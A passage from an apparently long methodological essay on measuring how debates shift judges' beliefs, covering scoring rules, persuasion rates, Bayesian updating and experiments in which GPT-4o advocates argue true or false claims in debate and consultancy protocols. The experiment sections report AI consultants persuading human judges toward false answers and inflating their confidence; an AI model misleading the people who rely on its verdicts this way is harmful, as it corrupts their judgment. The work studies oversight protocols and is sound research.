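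Researchers can avoid some of these problems. Judges in an experiment usually have no reason to help one side win, and they don't need to know how the researcher will score their answers. A researcher comparing two AI debaters can also have them swap sides, so neither benefits from always defending the less popular answer.

### The case for the rule

The simplest alternative is to count only the final vote. O'Connell rejects it because the side that was more popular at the start usually wins, almost regardless of what happens in the debate. Zhang and colleagues likewise value the before-and-after vote because it separates a debate's outcome from the audience's prior leaning. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* says that the format gives both sides an equal opportunity to present their arguments. Choosing the winner by final votes alone would fit poorly with that aim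 when one side starts far ahead.

A reader of Overcoming Bias questioned whether popular positions deserve any sympathy. The reader asked whether a position with 90% support shouldn't have arguments good enough to convince nine people for every one the other side convinces. With no undecided voters, a side with 90% support must convert opponents at nine times the rate at which it loses supporters just to stay level. The official rule treats equal numbers of converts as a draw, while its critics have equal rates of conversion in mind.

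Scoring by rates has its own bias, because under O'Connell's alternative a side that started with at least half the votes nearly always won. He concludes that the official rule is defensible for its purpose, since very lopsided audiences are rare.

The organizers also make only modest claims about the result. Epstein says that the vote is mainly for drama, and that the real judges are the tens of thousands of people who watch or listen later. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of Intelligence Squared U.S., told Drutman that people who vote the same way twice often say they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. He counts that as a victory, although measures of changed votes would miss it.

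None of these rules aims to identify the side that is right. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies that problem mathematically. In its model, an uninformed person hears two better-informed advocates who each want only to win, and the true state of the world limits which arguments each can make. The task is to design a rule under which the better course of action wins.

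### Signed shift, absolute shift and flip rate

The 100 voters in the example yield several figures, all of them correct.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain in each side's share | 18 points for, 12 points against |
| Change in the lead of "against" | Down 6 points, from 30 to 24 |
| Change in the "for" share of decided votes | Up 9 points, from 29% to 38% |
| Flip rate (people who switched between "for" and "against") | 7% |
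| People who changed their answer in any way | 37% |

Even people who run debates confuse these measures. Open to Debate describes an audience whose "against" share rose from 45% to 61%, and says this means 16% changed their minds. The 16 points are a net gain, so the share who changed their answers may be much larger.

The first three rows of the table report signed shifts, in which movement toward a stated position counts as positive and movement away from it as negative. For ratings on a scale, a researcher subtracts each judge's first rating from the final one, reverses the sign if the advocate argued for a lower rating, and averages the results. The absolute shift is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. It can reveal that a debate moved judges even when their signed shifts average to zero because they moved in opposite directions.

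Noise alone makes the absolute shift positive. In the earlier example of a 0–10 scale with a correlation of 0.8 between two ratings, the absolute shift from noise was about 1.01 points. If arguments then raise every judge's rating by half a point, the signed shift rises from 0 to 0.5, but the absolute shift rises only to about 1.09, because the arguments also offset some random downward changes. If the arguments instead raise half the judges' ratings by one point and lower the rest by one point, the absolute shift reaches about 1.31. An absolute shift, like a flip rate, therefore needs to be compared with the same measure in a control group.

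A similar problem affects averages for winners. Drutman calculated that the decided vote moved 10.3 points toward the winner in an average debate. But the winner is the side that gained more, so this average would be above zero even if people had changed their votes at random.

### Change scores and adjusted final scores

When an experiment has a control group, researchers can compare the two groups' change scores (final rating minus first rating) or their final ratings. They can also adjust the final ratings for the first ones by fitting this equation:

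final rating = a + b × first rating + c × group

Here "group" is 1 for judges who heard the arguments and 0 for the control group, so c is the estimated effect. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains that comparing change scores amounts to fixing b at 1, and comparing final ratings alone amounts to fixing it at 0. Adjustment estimates b from the data.

With random assignment, all three methods are right on average, but they differ when chance makes the groups unequal at the start. Suppose the arguments have no effect, the population mean is 5 and b is 0.8. By chance, the judges who will hear the arguments start at 6 on average and the control group starts at 5. Because of regression to the mean, the first group should end at 5.8, while the control group stays at 5. Comparing final ratings gives an effect of +0.8, and comparing change scores gives −0.2. Adjustment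 subtracts 0.8 × 1 from the final difference of 0.8 and correctly gives zero.

For this reason, Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend adjusting for the first rating whichever outcome a researcher chooses. Adjustment also gives more precise estimates than change scores. If the first and final ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.66, the standard error is about 10% larger with change scores than with adjustment. With the same spread but a correlation below 0.5, change scores are less precise than even the final ratings alone.

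Clifton and Clifton also warn that regression to the mean leaves change scores correlated with first ratings even when a treatment does nothing. If the first and second ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.8, the first rating and the change have a correlation of −0.32. Their advice covers ratings on a continuous scale, not yes-or-no votes.

Another common mistake is to test each group's change separately. A researcher might report that debate shifted judges significantly while consultancy did not, and conclude that debate was more persuasive. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* (Bland and Altman, 2011) shows that this procedure can find a false difference up to 50% of the time with two groups and 75% with three. The rate is highest when each group has an even chance of showing a significant change, because two groups with identical true changes will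 then give different results half the time. The remedy is to compare the groups directly.

### The persuasion rate

Adjusting for first ratings doesn't remove ceiling effects, which occur when judges have little room left to move. A judge who starts at 9 on a 10-point scale can rise by only one point, however good the argument is, and an advocate whose position already has 90% support can gain at most 10 percentage points.

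The persuasion rate addresses this by dividing the effect by the share of people who were not already persuaded. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007 in a study of how Fox News affected voting, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. If everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is:

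persuasion rate = (share who agree with the message − share who agree without it) ÷ (1 − share who agree without it)

A 10-point gain from 10% is a persuasion rate of 10/90, or 11%, while the same gain from 80% is a rate of 10/20, or 50%. If only some of the treatment group receives the message, researchers also divide by the difference in exposure between the groups. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of mailers that raise turnout by one point. If a tenth of the treatment group received one and turnout was already 80%, the rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

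The formula assumes that exposure to the message is random and that the message persuades the same fraction of people in every group. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) allow people to differ and define the persuasion rate as the probability that someone agrees with the message, given that they would not agree without it. Even with full exposure, their proof that the formula gives this probability assumes that the message pushes nobody the other way. With partial exposure, the usual measure does not in general equal the persuasion rate of any population, and a common approximation of it can exceed 100%.

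Debates are likely to violate the requirement that no one is pushed away from a side, because each side faces an opponent trying to do that. In the example with 100 voters, suppose the first votes show how people would have voted without the debate. The formula gives "for" a rate of 18/80, or 22.5%, and "against" a rate of 12/50, or 24%, which reverses the official result. These rates are too low because the formula subtracts the supporters each side lost. "For" won over 20 of the 80 people who had not supported it (25%), and "against" won over 17 of 50 (34%).

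The choice of denominator also affects comparisons. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish a forward rate, which divides the rise in agreement by the share of people who would not have agreed without the message, from a backward rate, which divides it by the share who agree after receiving the message. A rise from 10% to 20% has a forward rate of 11% and a backward rate of 50%, while a rise from 80% to 90% has a forward rate of 50% and a backward rate of 11%.

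### Weight of advice

Research on advice-taking uses a measure for numerical estimates. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is:

(final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 600 km and settles on 470 km, they have moved 70 km of the 200 km towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.35. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 when descriptions of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when they were neutral and 0.48 when they suggested high quality.

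The measure assumes that the advice is a number on the judge's own scale and that the judge moves some fraction of the way toward it. But some judges move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight, or past it, which gives a weight above 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. The weight is also unstable when the two are close. If the advice in the example were 401 km, a random change of 5 km in the judge's estimate would produce a weight of 5 or −5.

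An advocate in a debate rarely recommends a number. Researchers could treat the advocate as recommending 100% confidence in one answer, so that a judge who moves from 60% to 70% has a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. The calculation then has the same form as the persuasion rate. However, that assumption may not fit an advocate who argues only that an answer is more likely than the judge thinks.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision maker who combines a prior belief with advice, weighting each by how precise it seems. With one adviser, the advice gets a weight of r/(1 + r), where r is its perceived precision relative to the prior. In this model, a weight of 0.5 means that the decision maker trusts the advice as much as the prior, whether or not the advice deserves it.

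Neither the weight of advice nor the persuasion rate depends on the correct answer. If the cities are really 450 km apart, the ideal weight for the 600 km advice is 0.25, and a judge who gives it full weight ends up three times as far from the truth as before. Bailey and colleagues warn that this can happen when inaccurate advice appears to be of high quality. Similarly, an advocate who converts half of the unpersuaded has a persuasion rate of 50% whether the answer is true or false.

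## Would a rational judge who moves further judge better?

None of the measures in the previous section depends on which answer is correct. A rational judge who starts from a sound prior and follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, changes a verdict only after learning something. A researcher might therefore argue that a larger shift is evidence of better judgment, but even this judge may learn something without reaching better verdicts.

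### A judge who updates correctly

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The judge multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and consults a source that is right 80% of the time. The source is four times as likely to support a true claim (80%) as a false one (20%). If the source supports the claim, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the source rejects the claim, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 5.9%.

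An observation that is equally likely whether an answer is true or false leaves a rational judge's odds unchanged. For example, if advocates of false answers sound as confident as advocates of true ones, a confident tone does not move the judge.

The judge should also expect the next shift to average zero. Given a 20% prior, the chance that the source supports the claim is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The judge has a 32% chance of moving up to 50% and a 68% chance of moving down to 5.9%, so the expected later belief is 20%, the same as the prior. This holds for any evidence, because a judge who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and the Martingale Score measures violations of it in language models.

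Although the average shift is zero, the judge still expects to move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how much. Let p be the present belief, q the later belief, and E the average over everything the judge might hear. They measure movement by (q − p)² and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the judge is certain. Because E[q] = p, the expected movement is:

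E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

A rational judge's average squared movement equals the average fall in the judge's uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and falls to an average of 0.118, so both quantities are 0.042.

The equality also holds over several steps if the researcher adds up the squared movements. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The belief starts at 25% and drops to 0 if the first coin lands tails, for a total of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. Each total has a 50% chance, so the average is 3/16, which is the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Neither total is 3/16, so a researcher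 cannot use the equality to check whether a judge learned the right amount in a single case.

This result supports reading a shift as improvement because p(1 − p) is also a judge's expected Brier score when a stated probability of p is accurate. The claim is true with probability p, which gives a squared error of (1 − p)², and false with probability 1 − p, which gives p², so the average is p(1 − p). For a judge who starts with accurate probabilities and updates correctly, the expected squared shift therefore equals the expected improvement in the Brier score.

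Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, extend the idea to other decisions. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision, and a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision. They prove that when both measures come from the same decision, the expected information always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Squared movement and p(1 − p) both come from deciding what probability to state when the Brier score determines the reward.

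The average shift matches the improvement in Brier score only if the shifts are squared. Suppose judges start at 50% and update correctly. One debate moves each of them by 15 points, while another makes a quarter of them certain of the correct answer and leaves the rest at 50%. The first debate has the larger average absolute shift (15 points against 12.5), but the second has the larger average squared shift (0.0625 against 0.0225) and so improves the Brier score by 0.04 more. The average signed shift toward a fixed answer would be zero in both.

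### Overreaction

The equality relates movement to the judge's stated uncertainty. If the judge's probabilities are wrong, p(1 − p) no longer shows how large the errors will be.

Suppose a judge starts at 50% and consults a source that is right 60% of the time. The judge should move to 60% or 40%, depending on which answer the source supports. The expected Brier score is then 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for staying at 50%. A judge who instead jumps to 90% or 10% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. This judge's average squared movement is 16 times as large (0.16 against 0.01), but the score is worse than if the judge had ignored the source.

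In general, if the evidence justifies a probability of c and the judge states q, then:

expected Brier score = c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the evidence, and the second is the penalty for misreading the evidence. A judge who stays at the prior p incurs a penalty of (p − c)². Moving therefore improves on staying only if the judge moves in the right direction and less than twice as far as the evidence justifies. In the example, a judge who moves to 70% does no better than one who stays at 50%.

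A study that records only which answer the judge favors would not detect the overreaction. The judge at 60% and the judge at 90% both choose the source's answer, so both are right 60% of the time. But the judge at 90% is overconfident, which matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on the verdict.

Augenblick and Rabin's equality does not detect this error either. When the judge jumps from 50% to 90% or 10%, the stated uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09. That drop of 0.16 equals the squared movement. A single step of any size from exactly 50% passes their test. The error appears once a researcher adds the true answer as a final step. The judge then moves from 90% or 10% to the truth, which adds an expected squared movement of 0.33. The total is 0.49, nearly twice the initial uncertainty of 0.25.

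When the prior isn't 50%, a judge can move too much or too little in several ways. Augenblick and Rabin model a judge who gives the wrong weight to either the prior or the new evidence. They raise the odds for the misweighted one to a power, where 2 exaggerates it and ½ discounts it. The table applies their model to the earlier example, with a 20% prior and a source that is right 80% of the time.

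| Judge | Belief if the source supports the claim | Belief if the source rejects it | Average squared movement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the source | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Discounts the evidence | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.128 |
| Exaggerates the prior | 20% | 1.5% | 0.023 | 0.148 |
| Updates correctly | 50% | 5.9% | 0.042 | 0.118 |
| Discounts the prior | 67% | 11% | 0.075 | 0.128 |
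| Exaggerates the evidence | 80% | 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.148 |

The most accurate judge moves by an amount in the middle of the range. The judge who discounts the prior moves nearly seven times as much as the one who discounts the evidence, yet their expected Brier scores are the same. The judge who moves most is only slightly more accurate than one who ignores the source.

### How people respond to weak and strong evidence

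The strength of the evidence partly determines whether a larger shift is more likely to be an error or a correction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with two possible answers. The participants started at 50%, and the researchers knew exactly how reliable each signal was, so they could compare every response with the correct one.

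People moved too far after signals that were right less than 60% of the time, and not far enough after signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time. Errors were small between these levels, and the researchers estimate that people switch from moving too far to not moving far enough at about 64%. A jump from 50% to 90% on a 60% signal would therefore be far from typical in such a simple task. But people treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were, and at about that level of overreaction, moving is no better than staying put.

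The researchers think people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, and so treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. In line with this, both errors were larger among people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, and smaller among those who had completed more of the experiment. The pattern also appeared in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news carried little information, and too little when the outcome was near.

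The size of a shift doesn't show whether moving further made a judge more accurate. A larger shift may mean a larger error if the debaters' arguments are only weak evidence about the answer, but if the arguments contain decisive facts, the judges who move further may be correcting a tendency to move too little.

Repetition can turn weak evidence into a large shift. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count the same information more than once when it reaches them by several routes, so their beliefs move too far. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and a debater cites the same source in three rounds. The source justifies moving to 60%, but the judge treats each mention as independent evidence. The odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, and the judge reaches 77%. The judge's expected Brier score is then 0.27, worse than the 0.25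 from staying at 50%.

### Evidence chosen by an advocate

A judge can update perfectly and still reach no better verdicts if someone else controls the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants only correct verdicts and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert) but must report the full result honestly.

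With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor could order an investigation that always reveals the truth, and the judge would then convict in 30% of cases. But a less informative investigation produces more convictions. The best one for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7.

Among 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

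| Per 100 defendants | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Expected Brier score | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 70 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.21 |

The prosecutor's investigation changes 60 verdicts and leaves accuracy at 70%. Thirty of the changes are beneficial flips, in which the judge convicts a guilty defendant who would otherwise have gone free. The other 30 are harmful flips, in which the judge convicts an innocent one. Full disclosure changes 30 verdicts, and every change is beneficial. A researcher who ranked the two investigations by flip rate, or by movement toward the prosecutor's side, would choose the less accurate one.

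The judge's probabilities do improve, from an expected Brier score of 0.21 to 0.15, and the squared movement equals the improvement. The judge has learned that 40 defendants are certainly innocent, but would have acquitted them anyway. For the other 60, the news is just strong enough to change the verdict, but the new verdict is no more reliable than a coin toss. In Frankel and Kamenica's terms, the news has value for stating a probability but none for deciding whether to convict or acquit. This is the reverse of the earlier example of overreaction, where the choices improved and the probabilities got worse.

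The exact tie at 70% depends on assuming that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. If the judge required a 51% probability of guilt, the prosecutor would have to make the investigation slightly more informative. The judge would then convict about 59 defendants and reach the correct verdict about 71% of the time, so the shift would still greatly overstate the improvement.

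The example is more striking because the prosecutor must report every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American law comes close to requiring this, since prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. They also prove that a persuader who can commit to a way of gathering and reporting evidence gains at least as much as one who cannot, though this holds only when judges are rational and understand the persuader's incentives.

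Judges who don't allow for the selection of evidence can do worse. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the prosecutor always orders a complete investigation, and so treats every incriminating report as proof of guilt. The judge convicts the same 60 people but is now certain that all of them are guilty, including the 30 who are innocent. The average squared movement rises from 0.06 to 0.33, and the expected Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.21 with no investigation.

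Experiments suggest that this kind of mistake is common. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, showed some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many "jurors," who saw both sides, would favor the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned toward the side they had seen, and they were more confident and generally less accurate than people who saw both sides. Accuracy was judged against the jurors' opinions, so the experiment measured how well people allowed for missing arguments, not whether they reached the right legal verdict. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, a source decided what to pass on according to the audience's prior belief. A substantial share of participants estimated the overall average from only the information they were shown.

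In a consultancy, the judge similarly depends on one advocate for evidence, although the judge can ask questions. An opponent could help. In the courtroom example, half of the 60 convicted defendants are innocent, so a defense lawyer would gain from any further test that cleared some of them. Experiments are needed to measure how often debaters supply what their opponents leave out.

### When little or no movement is right

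The expected squared movement of a judge who updates correctly can't exceed the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p). The limit is 0.25 for a judge at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. Judges who already know a lot should therefore usually move less than judges who know nothing. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, language models without assigned beliefs were already far more accurate than people before the debate. The people had more room to improve, so even if both groups had responded perfectly to the same debates, a larger shift among the people would not have shown that they were better judges.

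The right shift can also be zero even when the judge has learned a lot. If one source with 60% reliability supports an answer and an equally reliable, independent source rejects it, a judge who started at 50% should go to 60% and then return to 50%. A pre-post design would record no shift, even though the judge now knows the main argument on each side. Any net shift would be an error, perhaps from giving too much weight to whichever argument came last.

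However, in many debates one side has better evidence, even when both sides get equal speaking time. A judge who always returned to the prior would be ignoring that difference. An average squared movement of zero across many such debates would mean that the judge had learned nothing relevant to the answers.

### Evidence from a forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments show how movement relates to accuracy when people follow the news instead of a debate. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014 about 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters could update their estimates whenever they liked. With each event's outcome added as a final belief, total squared movement was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty. Sixty-four percent of the forecasters moved more than their gain in certainty warranted.

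Random errors in reporting also create excess movement. But to explain the whole 20%, they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

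A person who updates correctly from a bad first forecast also moves too much by this measure, so the 20% figure does not show that the forecasters should have moved less. Suppose someone starts at 90% when the available evidence supports only 60%, and then learns the outcome. The expected squared movement is 0.33, but the person's stated uncertainty was only 0.09.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people from the same tournament who forecast independently and updated regularly. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the predicted score was 0.33 for someone with an average update of 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone with an average of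 31.

Most of this advantage came from better first forecasts. The size of a person's updates predicted the accuracy of their first forecasts almost three times as strongly as the accuracy of their last ones, which suggests that people who started close to the truth had less to correct. People who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate, so leaving a forecast unchanged was not a sign of skill. Frequent updaters made better last forecasts than other people, though their first forecasts were no better.

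The researchers also simulated larger and smaller updates for each person. Making every update 20–30% larger would have improved the last forecasts by 0.3%, while making every update smaller would have worsened the scores by up to 4%. Although people who moved further were worse forecasters on average, about 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones.

Poor first forecasts could reconcile this with Augenblick and Rabin's finding of too much movement, since a person who starts far from the truth may move a long way and still stop short. Atanasov and colleagues also found too much movement when they applied the same measure. The excess was concentrated among people who made large updates and was close to zero among those who made small ones. The simulation scored only last forecasts, so it would also miss earlier back-and-forth movement.

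Random assignment provides some evidence about cause. About half of the participants were randomly assigned to an hour of training in methods such as starting from base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and combining several sources. The training made updates 12% smaller and improved accuracy, although it never told people to make small updates. Atanasov and colleagues warn that just telling people to make smaller updates would probably not help, since shrinking everyone's updates in a simulation made forecasts worse.

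### Conditions for inferring better judgment from a larger shift

Suppose one debate format produces larger shifts than another. This would show that it improved the judges' probabilities more if all of the following were true:

- The judges' priors are calibrated, meaning that claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. To conclude that one group also ends up more accurate, the researcher needs both groups to start equally accurate.
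- The judges give the evidence the right weight. This includes allowing for repetition and for the advocates' choice of what to present.
- The researcher measures the squared change in stated probabilities and averages it over many questions.
- Random variation in the answers is small, or the researcher has subtracted it. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both answers add 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the average squared shift. That is twice the movement that a 60% source justifies in a judge who starts at 50%.

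If the aim is better decisions instead of better probabilities, the judges must also change their verdicts in the right cases. The judge in the prosecutor example meets every condition in the list but still convicts 30 innocent people.

If a researcher knows that judges react too weakly to evidence, a larger shift in response to the same evidence is an improvement until the judge has moved as far as the evidence justifies. A judge who moves a fraction k of the justified distance gains 2k − k² of the available improvement in the Brier score. Moving half the distance gains 75% of the improvement, moving the full distance gains all of it, moving one and a half times the distance gains 75% again, and moving twice the distance gains nothing.

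To use this rule, the researcher must know how much movement the evidence justifies. In a laboratory task, the experimenter sets the reliability of each signal and can calculate this amount. In a debate, researchers have to estimate the reliability of the arguments from questions with known answers, and on those questions they can measure the judges' accuracy directly.

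## When the right answer is known, does more movement go with more accuracy?

With an answer key, a researcher can sort changed verdicts into beneficial flips (wrong to right) and harmful flips (right to wrong). When both are shares of all judges:

flip rate = beneficial flips + harmful flips

accuracy gain = beneficial flips − harmful flips

The flip rate limits how much accuracy can change but doesn't determine the direction. If 10% of judges change their verdicts, accuracy may rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points, or stay the same. Random variation makes the flip rate an even weaker guide to the accuracy gain, because random flips raise the flip rate even when they cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged.

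Readers can also use the equations to calculate the shares of both kinds of flip from published totals. The share of beneficial flips is half the sum of the flip rate and the gain, and the share of harmful flips is half the difference between them.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19 claims

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The AI model GPT-4o played every advocate, and judges could question it over three rounds. The advocates could cite web sources that the judges did not have. Some sources were accurate and others were misinformation, so even an advocate of a false claim had something to cite. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

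| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flip rate | Beneficial flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Among mainstream judges, consultancy changed far more verdicts than debate and left the judges less accurate. The two protocols produced almost the same share of beneficial flips, so nearly all the extra movement under consultancy was harmful.

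Consultancy also moved skeptical judges more, but both protocols improved their accuracy. Consultancy corrected slightly more of their wrong verdicts than debate did, but it also overturned more of their correct ones. Final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). In both groups, consultancy would rank first by flip rate and debate by final accuracy.

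The difference between debate and consultancy is larger when the judges' confidence is taken into account. Rahman and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the judges' confidence in their verdicts. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Overall accuracy under consultancy fell by only 1.3 points, so most of the worsening came from overconfidence. Like the overreacting judge in the previous section, the consultancy judges would have scored better by giving every verdict a confidence of 50%.

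The way judges were selected weakens the comparison between protocols. Consultancy came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of its 68 judges for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice and may have been harder to mislead. Accuracy before the arguments was similar in the two protocols (63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy), but the judges could still have responded differently to arguments. The study also had no control condition without arguments, so the flip rates include an unknown amount of random variation.

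The version Rahman and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 keeps the main COVID-19 results and adds claims about climate change. Across the two topics, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points among human judges.

### Starting accuracy and the balance of flips

The share of beneficial flips depends partly on how many judges start out wrong, because only they can be corrected. Let a be the share of judges who are right at first, c the fraction of wrong judges whom the arguments correct, and m the fraction of right judges whom the arguments mislead. Then:

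accuracy gain = (1 − a) × c − a × m

Accuracy rises only if c/m is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of judges who start out right, c is the share of initially wrong judges who switch to the right answer, and m is the share of initially right judges who switch to a wrong one. If half the judges start out right, c only has to be greater than m. If 85% start out right, c has to be almost six times m.

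In the consultancy sessions on COVID-19, consultants who argued against the judge's first answer were more persuasive when they were correct. Correct consultants won over 62 of 83 judges (75%), while incorrect ones won over 71 of 140 (51%). But judges' first answers were right more often than wrong, so incorrect consultants had more judges to mislead, and the sessions produced more harmful flips (71) than beneficial ones (62).

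In the other sessions, the consultant supported the judge's first answer. Even so, 31 of the 225 judges (14%) switched to the answer nobody had defended. Some may have changed sides because they found the consultant's case so poor, but others were probably unsure and would have answered differently on a second try anyway. This switching rate gives a rough idea of how much movement can occur without successful persuasion.

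The same counts suggest why debate did better. In a debate, every judge who starts out wrong hears the correct answer defended, but also hears an opponent dispute it. In a consultancy, only about half of them hear it defended, but nobody disputes it. Across both belief groups, debate corrected 45% of the judges who started out wrong, while an unopposed correct consultant corrected 75%. Debate misled 15% of the judges who started out right, while an unopposed incorrect consultant misled 51%. An opponent seems to have weakened both kinds of persuasion, but false persuasion much more, though the selection of judges for the debates may account for part of this.

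The judges' initial confidence also mattered. Among those who started out right with a confidence of 40 or lower, consultancy misled 40.7% and debate misled 11.8%. Among confident judges who started out wrong, consultancy corrected 41.9% and debate corrected 33.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an opponent can also help a confident judge hold on to a mistake.

### People judging science and technology questions

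Carro and colleagues compared the same two protocols on 100 questions about topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so nothing carried over from earlier sessions. Two further groups read a debate and answered again before discussing the question, either with other people or with two AI models. Those pre-discussion answers provide more evidence about the effect of reading a debate.

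| Protocol | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Beneficial flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

The first two rows resemble the results for mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims. The flip rate was 42.5% for consultancy and 25% for debate, but the shares of beneficial flips were nearly equal. Consultancy's extra flips were harmful, and it slightly lowered accuracy.

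A flip rate of 42.5% with accuracy near 50% could mean that many judges adopted whichever answer the consultant defended. If every judge had done so, final accuracy would have been 50%, because the consultant defended each answer equally often. Random guessing would also leave accuracy at about 50%, but judges who were guessing would have had no reason to become more confident. Confidence rose from 57 to 73 under consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 under debate.

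Debate's advantage over consultancy is 18.8 points when measured by change in accuracy, which rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy. The advantage is 8.9 points when measured by final accuracy, because the debate group started about 10 points lower. Adjusting final verdicts for first verdicts, as described in the section on scoring rules, gives a result between these two. The intervals below are approximate calculations from the published counts.

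| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first verdicts | 12.4 points | −2 to 27 |

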